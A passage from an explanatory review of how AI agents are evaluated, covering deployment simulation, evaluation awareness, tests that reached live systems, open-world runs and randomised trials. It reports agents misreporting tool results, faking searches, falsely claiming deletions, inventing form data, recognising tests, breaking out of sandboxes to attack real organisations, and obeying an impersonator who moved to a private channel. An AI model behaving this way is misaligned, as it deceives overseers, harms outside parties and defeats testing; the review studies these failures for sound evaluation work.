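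The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Williams and colleagues put some weight on this, since large changes matter most for a release. However, the comparison favors their method, because a forecast of no change is bound to be far off wherever the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. The rates below, from their results for GPT-5.4, show how uneven the forecasts were.

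| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

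The forecast that the new model would misreport its tools three times as often was almost exactly right, and would be useful to a shop before it switched models. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, was 21 times as frequent as forecast. The previous model's rate would have been a better guide, off by a factor of only about three. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but a user of the method cannot tell in advance whether a particular forecast is off by a factor of 1.5 or 21.

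To find out where the errors came from, the team compared GPT-5.4's real rate with its rates when it regenerated responses in its own conversations and in GPT-5.2's. A difference between the real rate and the regenerated rate in its own conversations must come from the environment, meaning anything in the simulation that worked differently from ChatGPT. A difference between the two regenerated rates must come from the conversations, because the users in GPT-5.2's conversations were writing to the older model. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched ChatGPT exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause of the environment errors was generating responses with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected.

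This is encouraging for a chatbot whose successive versions do much the same job, but less so for an agent that gets new powers. If the shop lets its agent send replacement goods as well as money, customers will start asking for replacements, and the old conversations contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

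OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The automatic search would have found one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

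Outsiders without access to OpenAI's conversations can do some of this with public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor could accept that error for a chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report no comparable test using public records of agents.

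### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next response may involve hundreds of tool calls, and each call needs a result. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Rebuilding the exact state of every service at the time is usually impossible.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They took roughly 120,000 episodes in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 take over from the user's last message. The simulator had access to the original episode, so it could return the same result for the same call. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run many of the commands. It could search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to some network services.

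Another GPT-5.4-based judge tested how realistic the simulations were. It saw the beginning of an episode followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation used none of the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. When the simulation used all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

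This is a striking improvement, but a simulation can look real and still predict badly. Suppose that real services time out in 1% of episodes, that simulated services never do, and that the two are otherwise identical. A perfect judge would identify the real ending whenever it contained a timeout and would have to guess in the other 99% of comparisons. It would then mistake the simulated ending for the real one in 0.99 × 50% = 49.5% of comparisons, the same figure as in the experiment. So the result is compatible with a simulator that never produces some uncommon event. The simulator does copy failures from the original episode where it can. But Williams and colleagues remark that unexpected tool failures often bring out misbehaviour, so a large share of the harm could occur in the 1% of episodes that such a simulator misses.

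The judge is also given only text. If a simulated payment service returns "refund accepted", the judge can be used to check whether real confirmations have that format, but not whether the bank would have accepted this particular refund, because that depends on account details that aren't in the episode. This limitation matters a great deal when predicting the outcome of a particular action, but less when estimating an average rate, as long as the simulated services refuse requests about as often as the real ones and in similar circumstances.

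A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 regenerated its own coding episodes with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the rates matched the real ones roughly within the margin of error. This is strong evidence for the easiest case, because a model rerunning its own episode will probably stay close to the recorded path, where the recorded answers help most. OpenAI also used the experiment to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Comparing that forecast with GPT-5.5's real coding episodes would be a much harder and more informative test of the simulated tools.

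### Evaluation awareness

A test can also give misleading results if the model recognises it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished episodes to separate copies of the model and asked whether each episode came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight.

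| Source of the episodes | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability benchmarks | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

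The first column measures how well the model can recognise tests when asked, not how often it notices them unprompted. Much of the recognition came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model that recognises a mathematics exam as an exam has little reason to change its answers. Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests were from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The results of the scheming tests are more worrying, because these tests are meant to show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and in more than half of them it reasoned about being checked.

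Using real conversations largely removes the problem of models recognising a test, because real people wrote them. The problem may return in agent episodes, where every invented tool output is a possible clue. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of recognition also misses any that the model doesn't write down. Testers increasingly measure awareness of being tested alongside behaviour. For instance, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also examined how well they could tell such a test from real use.

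A model may also behave worse when it recognises a test. After its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic built simulations of the situation and counted how often each model did something severely harmful. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the worst incident, did so in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after stating in their reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Because they were right, the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet. It still isn't reassuring, because Mythos 5 had called the real internet a simulation during the original incident.

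### Tests that reached live systems

Those incidents happened because people believed that a test environment was sealed when it was not. Irregular had built a scenario in which agents attack a fictional company on a simulated network. The environment had unintended internet access, and the company's invented name matched a real domain, which Irregular's initial check had missed. A few agents targeted the real domain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that its models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew otherwise.

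Anthropic discovered that its models had gained access to real organisations' systems only because it checked its test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI. OpenAI had said that its own models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained such access. The two organisations it could initially reach had not noticed. The Record reports that OpenAI and Meta also said their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total.

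Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But testing a model before release takes thousands of simulations, and at a rate of one in 10,000, a series of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. The count also depends on how well people search. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026 because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August, about seven months after the test had left its sandbox. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe.

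The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools for a security exercise, according to its *Incident Report*. The assumption that the agents would use the connection only for the exercise proved wrong, although none of them broke out of the test environment. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured a maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

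The exercise had no purpose-built monitoring. General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI also found that faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. It warns that these were a few events under very specific conditions and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for these models in ordinary use.

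It does show that the claim that "the agent cannot affect anything outside" the test environment needs its own evidence. An instruction saying there is no internet access is not such evidence, and neither is a lack of known incidents if nobody has looked for them. Singh and colleagues give a grade of "strong" only if both the boundary and the way of intervening have been tested. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. Irregular wants to repeat such checks before every run, since someone may later register a domain that matches a fictional company used in the test.

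Irregular argues that some security tests need controlled internet access rather than complete isolation, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it would understate what a model can do. AISI is now building finer controls over which connections its agents can make, and requires testers to justify internet access.

The shop would have the same problem if somebody left the password for the real payment service in the sandbox. Before each batch of runs, the shop can easily check for routes out of the sandbox by trying, from inside it, to pay itself one cent and to email an address that it watches. If either the payment or the email arrives, it can cancel the batch. This test covers only the routes that somebody thought of, so the shop should also monitor what leaves the sandbox while the agents are running.

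## Single live runs studied in detail

Some researchers give an agent one long task in the outside world and closely study everything it did, so that the test includes the real customers and banks that a sandbox leaves out. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. The shop could let its agent handle every complaint for a week, with real money, while two employees read along. This would give it a very long log of a single run.

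Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to distinguish such a study from a benchmark, which is a large set of tasks that a program usually grades automatically:

- Openness: the agent works among live users, services or platforms.
- Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks, in many steps that depend on each other.
- Number of tasks: there is only one, or few enough to inspect each closely.
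- Human intervention: people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: evaluators mainly read logs instead of calculating a score.

No single dimension decides whether a run belongs in this category. The category is rather loose, since Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, even though the project ran in a sandbox. Openness matters most for actions that nobody can isolate or undo, and a compiler project provides little evidence about those actions.

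### Why give up repeatability

Kapoor and colleagues argue against relying on benchmarks because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Scores can also be too low, because an agent that could do the job may fail when a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In a single live run, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, which is impractical across hundreds of tasks. Long runs are also expensive. The compiler cost about $20,000, too much to repeat a few hundred times for a reliable average.

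They accept this because they want to know the best an agent can do with enough money and help. Something that works today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and institutions need time to prepare.

They also list drawbacks of this approach. The obstacles to replay also make it hard to rank agents or compare one year's test with the next, and two groups running nominally the same test may get results they can't compare. A success under favourable conditions doesn't show that the agent is reliable. Judging the result takes a lot of experts' time. Readers can miss things in a log, which for a long task may run to hundreds of millions of tokens. The more people help the agent, the harder it is to tell what it achieved by itself.

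### An agent publishes an iPhone app

The first study in Kapoor and colleagues' project, CRUX, had an agent build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They asked for a simple app because they were more interested in the bureaucracy around it than in the programming. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance questionnaires, prepare screenshots and get the app through Apple's review.

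The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, an Apple developer account and an account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The team first did two dry runs that stopped before submission, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50.

The team told the agent that this was a test and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. A capable agent would probably have guessed that it was being tested, and evaluation awareness is a smaller problem when testing ability, since an agent can't publish an app by pretending to.

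The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app for review. It then checked the review status until Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four of these had nothing to do with the agent's ability. Apple blocks software from clicking through sensitive dialogs such as two-factor authentication, a person had to approve the release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was avoidable. The agent could not find login details it already had, but after a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and carried on. Kapoor and colleagues say attributing the crash to infrastructure was a judgment call. A company planning to run its own agent in OpenClaw might well count the crash as a failure, because its app would be stuck either way.

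The team learned only from the log that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction. The agent had asked the team about the login details but not about the phone number. Apple approved the app anyway. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instruction about avoidable help may have encouraged the invention, so penalising questions to get a cleaner measure of autonomy may lead agents to make up information. The invented number did no harm here, but a refund agent that fills a blank field with a plausible account number could send money to a stranger.

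The log also showed why the run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking the review status every five minutes. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. At $35 an hour, ten days would have cost about $8,400.

Publication was weak evidence of the app's quality. The app's sound switch does nothing, and its store screenshots have visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

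### What one run proves

Let p be the probability that the same agent, with the same set-up and help, would succeed at the same task. If p were 5% or less, a single run would have at most a 5% chance of success, so one success shows with 95% confidence only that p is above 5%. At the same confidence level, one failure shows only that p is below 95%. The bounds tighten slowly with more runs.

| Result | Success rate, at 95% confidence | Cost at $1,000 a run |
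|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | Above 5% | $1,000 |
| 3 successes in 3 | Above 37% | $3,000 |
| 10 successes in 10 | Above 74% | $10,000 |
| 29 successes in 29 | Above 90% | $29,000 |
| 1 failure in 1 run | Below 95% | $1,000 |
| 3 failures in 3 | Below 63% | $3,000 |

One run is very little evidence of how often an agent succeeds, but some decisions only require knowing that it can succeed. If the success rate for apps were only 5%, a spammer would need 20 tries on average, or about $500 per published app at $25 a try, provided they could get past the steps that Apple reserves for people. That is cheap enough to worry an app store, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it. A company deciding whether to let the same agent publish its apps unattended needs to know the success rate, and would have to pay for many more runs to estimate it.

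The bound also depends on evaluators reporting every try. With a success rate of p, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a rate of 5%, that is 51% for 14 tries and 95% for 59. If a team left out two failures that came before its one success, counting them would lower the bound from 5% to 1.7%. The same problem can arise across a field when many groups try something and only the successful ones write it up.

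The phone number shows that the agent can invent personal details, but the same reasoning does not show that it does so in more than 5% of such runs, because nobody had named that behaviour in advance. If an agent could do a hundred different odd things, each with a 1% chance per run, about 63% of runs would contain at least one. A careful reader will therefore find something strange in most logs, even if each behaviour is rare. To estimate how often the agent invents details, the team would have to count them in fresh runs.

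### Agents attempt AI research

A failed live run is harder to interpret, as the next CRUX study shows. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls a shadow evaluation, in which agents received the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

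The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 for model use, web access and rented processors for experiments. The team intervened to work around a software fault, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

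The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders also found that the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and gave up the ambitious ones after weak negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

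Kirgis and colleagues sort the problems into five kinds:

- poor judgment about what is worth publishing
- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to back out of dead ends
- poor awareness of time and money
- drift away from instructions

The logs contain clear examples of the last three. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was in the agents' instructions.

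A third run used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the question about tables. The run failed in similar ways, but this time the agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days.

Three failures in three runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so the count is weak evidence. The logs are better evidence because similar weaknesses appeared with two different models and two different control programs, which a single unlucky choice early in a run would not explain. The study's design may still have contributed to the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already chosen their own approach to each question. Kirgis and colleagues plan follow-up runs with more papers and newer models,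 including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Agents among people who push back

Nobody tried to make the agent fail in either CRUX study. From June 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent run a small automated store in Anthropic's office, and found that customers of a real shop will try to make it fail. Kapoor and colleagues describe three phases of the project. In the first, the agent managed stock, prices and customers for several weeks and lost a lot of money through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In the second, newer models ran stores in several places and made a profit each week, but *Wall Street Journal* staff who set out to manipulate the agent got it to give its stock away. In the third, an agent called Luna has a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and is responsible for hiring its staff.

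Profit depends on who the customers are, even though measuring it doesn't require a grader's opinion. The weekly profits and the giveaway both come from the second phase, so a profitable month with friendly office workers is poor evidence of how the agent would do with determined bargain hunters. It is also hard to say why the second phase went better, because more than the model had changed.

AI Village, which the organisation AI Digest has run since April 2025, follows agents for much longer. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards open-ended goals such as raising money for charity or finding newsletter subscribers. It costs about $50,000 a year. Because the project has run for so long, the organisers can watch successive models attempt similar work. They reported that agents often invented facts and got stuck in unproductive loops in 2025, but that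 the models of late that year were clearly better. The agents can also involve outsiders who haven't agreed to take part, as when they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, has the most adversarial of these designs. In February 2026, the team set up six agents in OpenClaw, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The paper presents eleven case studies of things going wrong and describes several attacks that failed.

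In one case, a researcher told an agent named Ash a secret and then asked the agent to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some pressure, and after twice asking the researcher to confirm, it wiped its own email set-up, which cut off its owner's access to the mailbox through Ash, and said the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. In another case, Ash said it had erased a person's details, but it had only removed them from its files and still had them in the current conversation.

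These false reports matter for any evaluation that relies on an agent's own account. If the refund agent writes "your money is on its way", the shop still has to check the payment service's records to learn whether the money moved.

Small changes in an attack often decided whether it worked. One agent refused to reveal a social security number that was in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked to. An agent named Ash noticed when somebody on a shared channel took its owner's display name. But when the impostor opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, it obeyed orders to delete its memory files. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this method.

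Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so their study can't produce a failure rate, and they don't claim one. They argue that one concrete example is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a lot of evidence. They are right, but persistent attackers will find examples even in fairly good systems. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This is still a problem for an agent that anybody can write to, because real attackers can keep trying too.

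The set-up was also too permissive. OpenClaw advises against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, and these agents had unrestricted command-line access. The case studies therefore show what can happen to a carelessly installed agent, but they are weaker evidence about one that a competent team has secured.

People watching a live run can also misread it. Early in the study, two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then deliberately tried to create a loop. Two agents instructed to answer each other did so for about an hour, then stopped by themselves.

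### Reading the logs

All of these studies depend on someone reading records of what the agents did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a systematic way to do this in four steps.

Evaluators first decide which claim the analysis should test, because that determines which errors are acceptable. Someone looking for deleted databases should search broadly and accept false alarms, since the cases are rare and easy to confirm by hand. Measuring whether a behaviour is associated with success requires avoiding both false alarms and misses. Evaluators then check that the log contains the information they need. To judge whether an agent broke the rules, for example, they need its full instructions, which may be spread across the test, the control program and the model provider's own settings. Next, they read examples and write a rubric that states when a behaviour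 counts as present. A language model can apply the rubric to thousands of logs, and people check its results on a sample that wasn't used to write the rubric. Finally, evaluators compare how common the behaviour is in successes and in failures, and avoid claims about causes unless they have run an experiment.

The paper tries this on the airline version of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from a simulated customer. This is close to the refund agent's job. The evaluators examined logs from 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

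That is a big correction for a widely used test, though it may be somewhat one-sided. The evaluators began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which is a good way to find unfair failures. Finding undeserved passes would require a separate search, and removing them could lower the scores.

A second analysis covered 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pressing for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The two had roughly equal benchmark scores, so a shop choosing between them by score would have missed this difference.

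According to the paper, an unexpected shortcut matters even when the outcome is right, because an evaluation is supposed to predict what the agent will do next time. If the refund agent always picks the customer's most recent order without reading the complaint, it will pass every test in which the customer has ordered only once. Anyone reading the log would see the problem before the agent handled a customer with two orders.

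Reading logs can also show whether the test itself worked. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent can solve a task from whether the evaluation ran as intended, and its example uses logs from 40 security challenges to check the latter.

Even careful reading can't fill the gaps in a log. Ash's log contained the announcement that the secret was gone, but the evidence to the contrary was on another company's server. The record of an agent's reasoning is often incomplete too. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the leading developers now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text, so an outside evaluator may never see the passage that would explain an action.

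The amount of text is also a problem, and evaluators increasingly use other models to read it. Chen and colleagues warn that these tools need evaluating too. The paper on log analysis offers one answer: finding one behaviour in a stretch of text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be an adequate reader without being a reliable agent. That is plausible, but it has to be shown for each behaviour, so people should check a sample of the model's labels. Runs with several agents are even harder to study because, according to *Transect* (2026), the ways agents delegate and coordinate make it difficult to separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up.

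### Are these studies scientific?

Each live run is a single case with no standard procedure, and others have no clean way to repeat it, so critics can easily dismiss such runs as anecdotes. Kapoor and colleagues accept this description and do not expect better methods to fully remove these faults. They argue that the studies answer questions benchmarks can't, by giving early warning of new abilities and exposing what automatic grading overlooks. They also argue that standardisation is part of why benchmarks miss so much of real work. Although nobody can repeat a run, publishing its log lets others check the researchers' claims about it and look for things they missed.

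This is a good defence of the claim that an agent can do something, or that a certain kind of failure exists. It is a weaker defence of explanations, because the researchers choose the task, decide which interventions count, and pick out what seems important in the log. Practice has also fallen short of the defence. In Kapoor and colleagues' survey of earlier open-world evaluations, almost every one lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or an account of costs. They make six recommendations:

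1. State which ability the run is meant to measure and what would follow from a success. The C compiler impressed people who compared it with earlier agents and disappointed those who compared it with professional compilers, partly because it was unclear what the project was testing.
2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, how and why they did.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
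4. Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies. This might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.
5. Do dry runs first, so that faults in the set-up don't spoil the real one.
6. Report the cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have changed the result.

Kirgis and colleagues add a safeguard against their own expectations. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and that coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or something else. They also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical trouble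 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers fixed by hand.

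## Staged releases and randomised trials in real use

After a week of live refunds, a shop knows what its agent did but not how the same customers would have fared with a clerk. It can estimate this, on average, by assigning each complaint at random to the agent or a clerk. The two groups of customers then differ only by chance in what they bought, how angry they are and how good their case is, so the clerks' average result estimates what the agent's customers would have got from clerks. This is why, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, a randomised trial lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment rather than to pre-existing differences.

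The estimate is noisy, and measuring rare outcomes takes very large groups. Suppose clerks make 1% of refunds wrongly and the agent 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test, each group needs about 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² complaints, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. That comes to about 2,300. If the rates were one and two in 10,000, each group would need about 235,000. Trials therefore work well for measuring satisfaction, cost and everyday mistakes, but poorly for disasters.

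### From shadow operation to an A/B test

A cautious shop would begin with shadow operation, in which the agent proposes how to handle each customer complaint and a clerk decides whether to take that action. The complaints come from real customers, but a wrong refund goes out only if the clerk approves it.

Utah has tried a staged release with AI prescribing. A state office can temporarily waive a rule for one company to gather evidence about an AI product. In the office's first prescribing pilot, Doctronic's agent handles requests to renew existing prescriptions, and in the first phase a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest,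 they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. So if the agent had acted alone, about 6.5% of all requests would have led to a renewal that a physician was not yet ready to approve. The agent referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who judged 31% of those referrals overcautious.

Agreement with physicians is a limited measure of an agent's performance. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physician reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good result, but the physicians and the agent may make the same mistake. The physicians also judged each case on information the agent had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a side effect, they would not know about it either. A stricter design would have some physicians question the patient themselves and decide before seeing the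 agent's recommendation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

The shop can only learn what a blocked refund would have led to by letting the agent act. Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent, describes releasing new versions in small steps. It first replays a few thousand past conversations through the current version and the new one. The new version may then run beside the live one, unseen by customers, so that engineers can check for errors and delays. Next, it handles 1% of the traffic, then more. Fin decides whether the change is an improvement using an A/B test, which splits live traffic at random between the two versions.

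In one 2024 change, Fin gave its agent the full conversation to read instead of a summary. An automated check found that the new version had started promising things it couldn't do, such as telling customers it had already processed their refunds. Fin spent about two months fixing this before release. Fin is a vendor describing its own methods, but it is candid about how a single measure can mislead. For example, an agent can raise the share of conversations it resolves by making it harder to reach a person.

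A release to 1% of customers limits the evidence as much as the harm. If the shop gets 1,000 complaints a day, the agent handles 70 in a week. A fault that affects 5% of complaints has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in that week, while one that affects 0.1% has a 7% chance. Collecting the 2,300 complaints needed for the comparison with clerks would take 230 days.

### What field experiments have found

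The largest randomised comparison of an AI agent with people in hiring is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an experiment on job interviews run with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned 67,056 of them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups. These figures come from *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring.

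With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI interviews would do worse. But eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes.

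Nearly four in five of the applicants who were given a choice picked the AI interviewer. If the firm had let everyone choose instead of assigning interviewers at random, it could not have separated the effect of the interviewer from differences between applicants who prefer an AI and those who prefer a human. The trial is strong evidence that an agent can collect useful information from applicants, but much weaker evidence about letting an agent hire people, because recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

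Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has tested an agent more like the refund agent. In an earlier trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the company randomised 5,940 customer service workers, and the AI only suggested replies for a person to send. The agent it tested in August 2024 conducts the chat and carries out the service task itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on standardised problems while handling all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. The paper compares how each group's results changed between the two weeks before the agent's introduction and the 17 days after it, so that lasting differences between workers would cancel out.

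| Effect of introducing the agent | Chats the agent could take | Chats left to people | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | No clear change |
| Customer returns with the same issue within 7 days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Customers got their problems solved about as often, and faster, but they liked the experience less. A shop that measured only speed and repeat contacts would have missed the drop in satisfaction. Customers rated only 17% of chats, but the share was similar in both groups, which eases the serious concern that the agent changed who leaves a rating.

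Wang and colleagues also asked when human supervision helps, but their evidence on this is weaker. The agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats alone. In 8.6%, monitoring software detected that the customer was frustrated and called in a worker. These chats ended with ratings 0.928 points lower than control-group chats matched on twelve recorded characteristics. But the software did not select these chats at random, and the matching could miss how easily a customer gets frustrated, which is hard to record. Some of these customers would probably have given a human a poor rating too, in which case the comparison exaggerates the harm.

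The largest recent trial of an agent that takes actions comes from a company with a product to sell. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to a sales agent called Javo, an agent using a general-purpose model, or no agent. Twenty of the sites also had a human-chat group. The agents could fill a shopping cart or start a booking. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

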